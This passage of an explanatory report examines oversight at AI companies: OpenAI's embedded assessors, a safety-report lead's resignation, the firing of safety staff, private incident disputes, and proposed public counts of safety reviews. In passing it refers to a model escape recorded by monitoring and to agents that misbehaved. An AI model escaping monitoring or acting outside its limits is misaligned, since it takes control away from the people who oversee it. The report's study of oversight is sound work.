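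OpenAI has also begun to bring in outsiders. In November it announced that staff from four safety and research organizations would work as "embedded assessors", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but many safety researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of that. Assessors with narrower access could miss the kind of withheld example that changed METR's view of Anthropic. Even with full access, they could find and report a problem but could not stop a model.

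### Staff who leave

Employees who cannot stop a model can still resign. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

Both statements could be true. OpenAI had just halted its most advanced training for eleven days, which supports its reply. But a company can react firmly to an escape that monitoring has recorded and still ignore quieter warnings from the people who write its reports. One resignation is not enough to establish how often that happened. Robinson's job makes his complaint more informative than most, because he had to know what the safety teams had found in order to write the reports. But the person who writes a safety report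 cannot veto a deployment, and neither could the security analyst who warned the retailer about unlimited payouts.

In the same month, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the board's committee and the Safety Advisory Group, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the company's norms at the time. One of them had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, when, according to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies. They warn that former colleagues no longer know what might get them fired, and they ask for clear rules on working with outside safety groups.

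The letter gives one side of a dispute over dismissals, and the employer may have reasons it cannot discuss. The fear the letter describes would weaken oversight whether or not the firings were justified. A director can halt a release only after learning of a reason to do so, and in 2022 that happened only because an employee was willing to stop a director in a hallway. With written rules on what staff may tell directors and outside reviewers, such warnings would depend less on an employee's courage.

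### Refusals and disputes that stay private

OpenAI publishes some incidents in which its agents misbehaved. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree, according to 日本時事新聞. The group only advises on whether to deploy a model. Because the publication policy covers incidents, it may not apply when someone stops a model before it causes one.

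Suppose a company's safety group objects to ten plans in a year. Researchers change five of the plans before any executive hears of the objections, and drop two more. Executives accept two of the remaining objections and reject the last, and the model involved later causes an incident. Outsiders would see only the rejected objection, if they saw any, and could conclude that the group has no influence, although it got its way nine times out of ten. They could equally mistake a group that lost all ten objections for an effective one if nothing went wrong that year.

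Companies have some good reasons to keep failed reviews and internal disputes private. Announcing that a model failed its review could reveal its capabilities to competitors or its weaknesses to attackers. Employees may also argue more freely when they don't expect their words to be published. As a result, most of what the public knows about these disputes comes from journalists, former staff and lawsuits, such as Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026 and produced testimony on safety review. These sources, like official inquiries, tend to reveal conflicts that ended badly or left someone angry.

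Simple counts would reveal much less that is sensitive. OpenAI could publish how many models went through each of its new reviews, how many failed or passed with conditions, how often managers rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and how often the board reversed the managers. Anthropic could report how often its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer disagreed and who prevailed.
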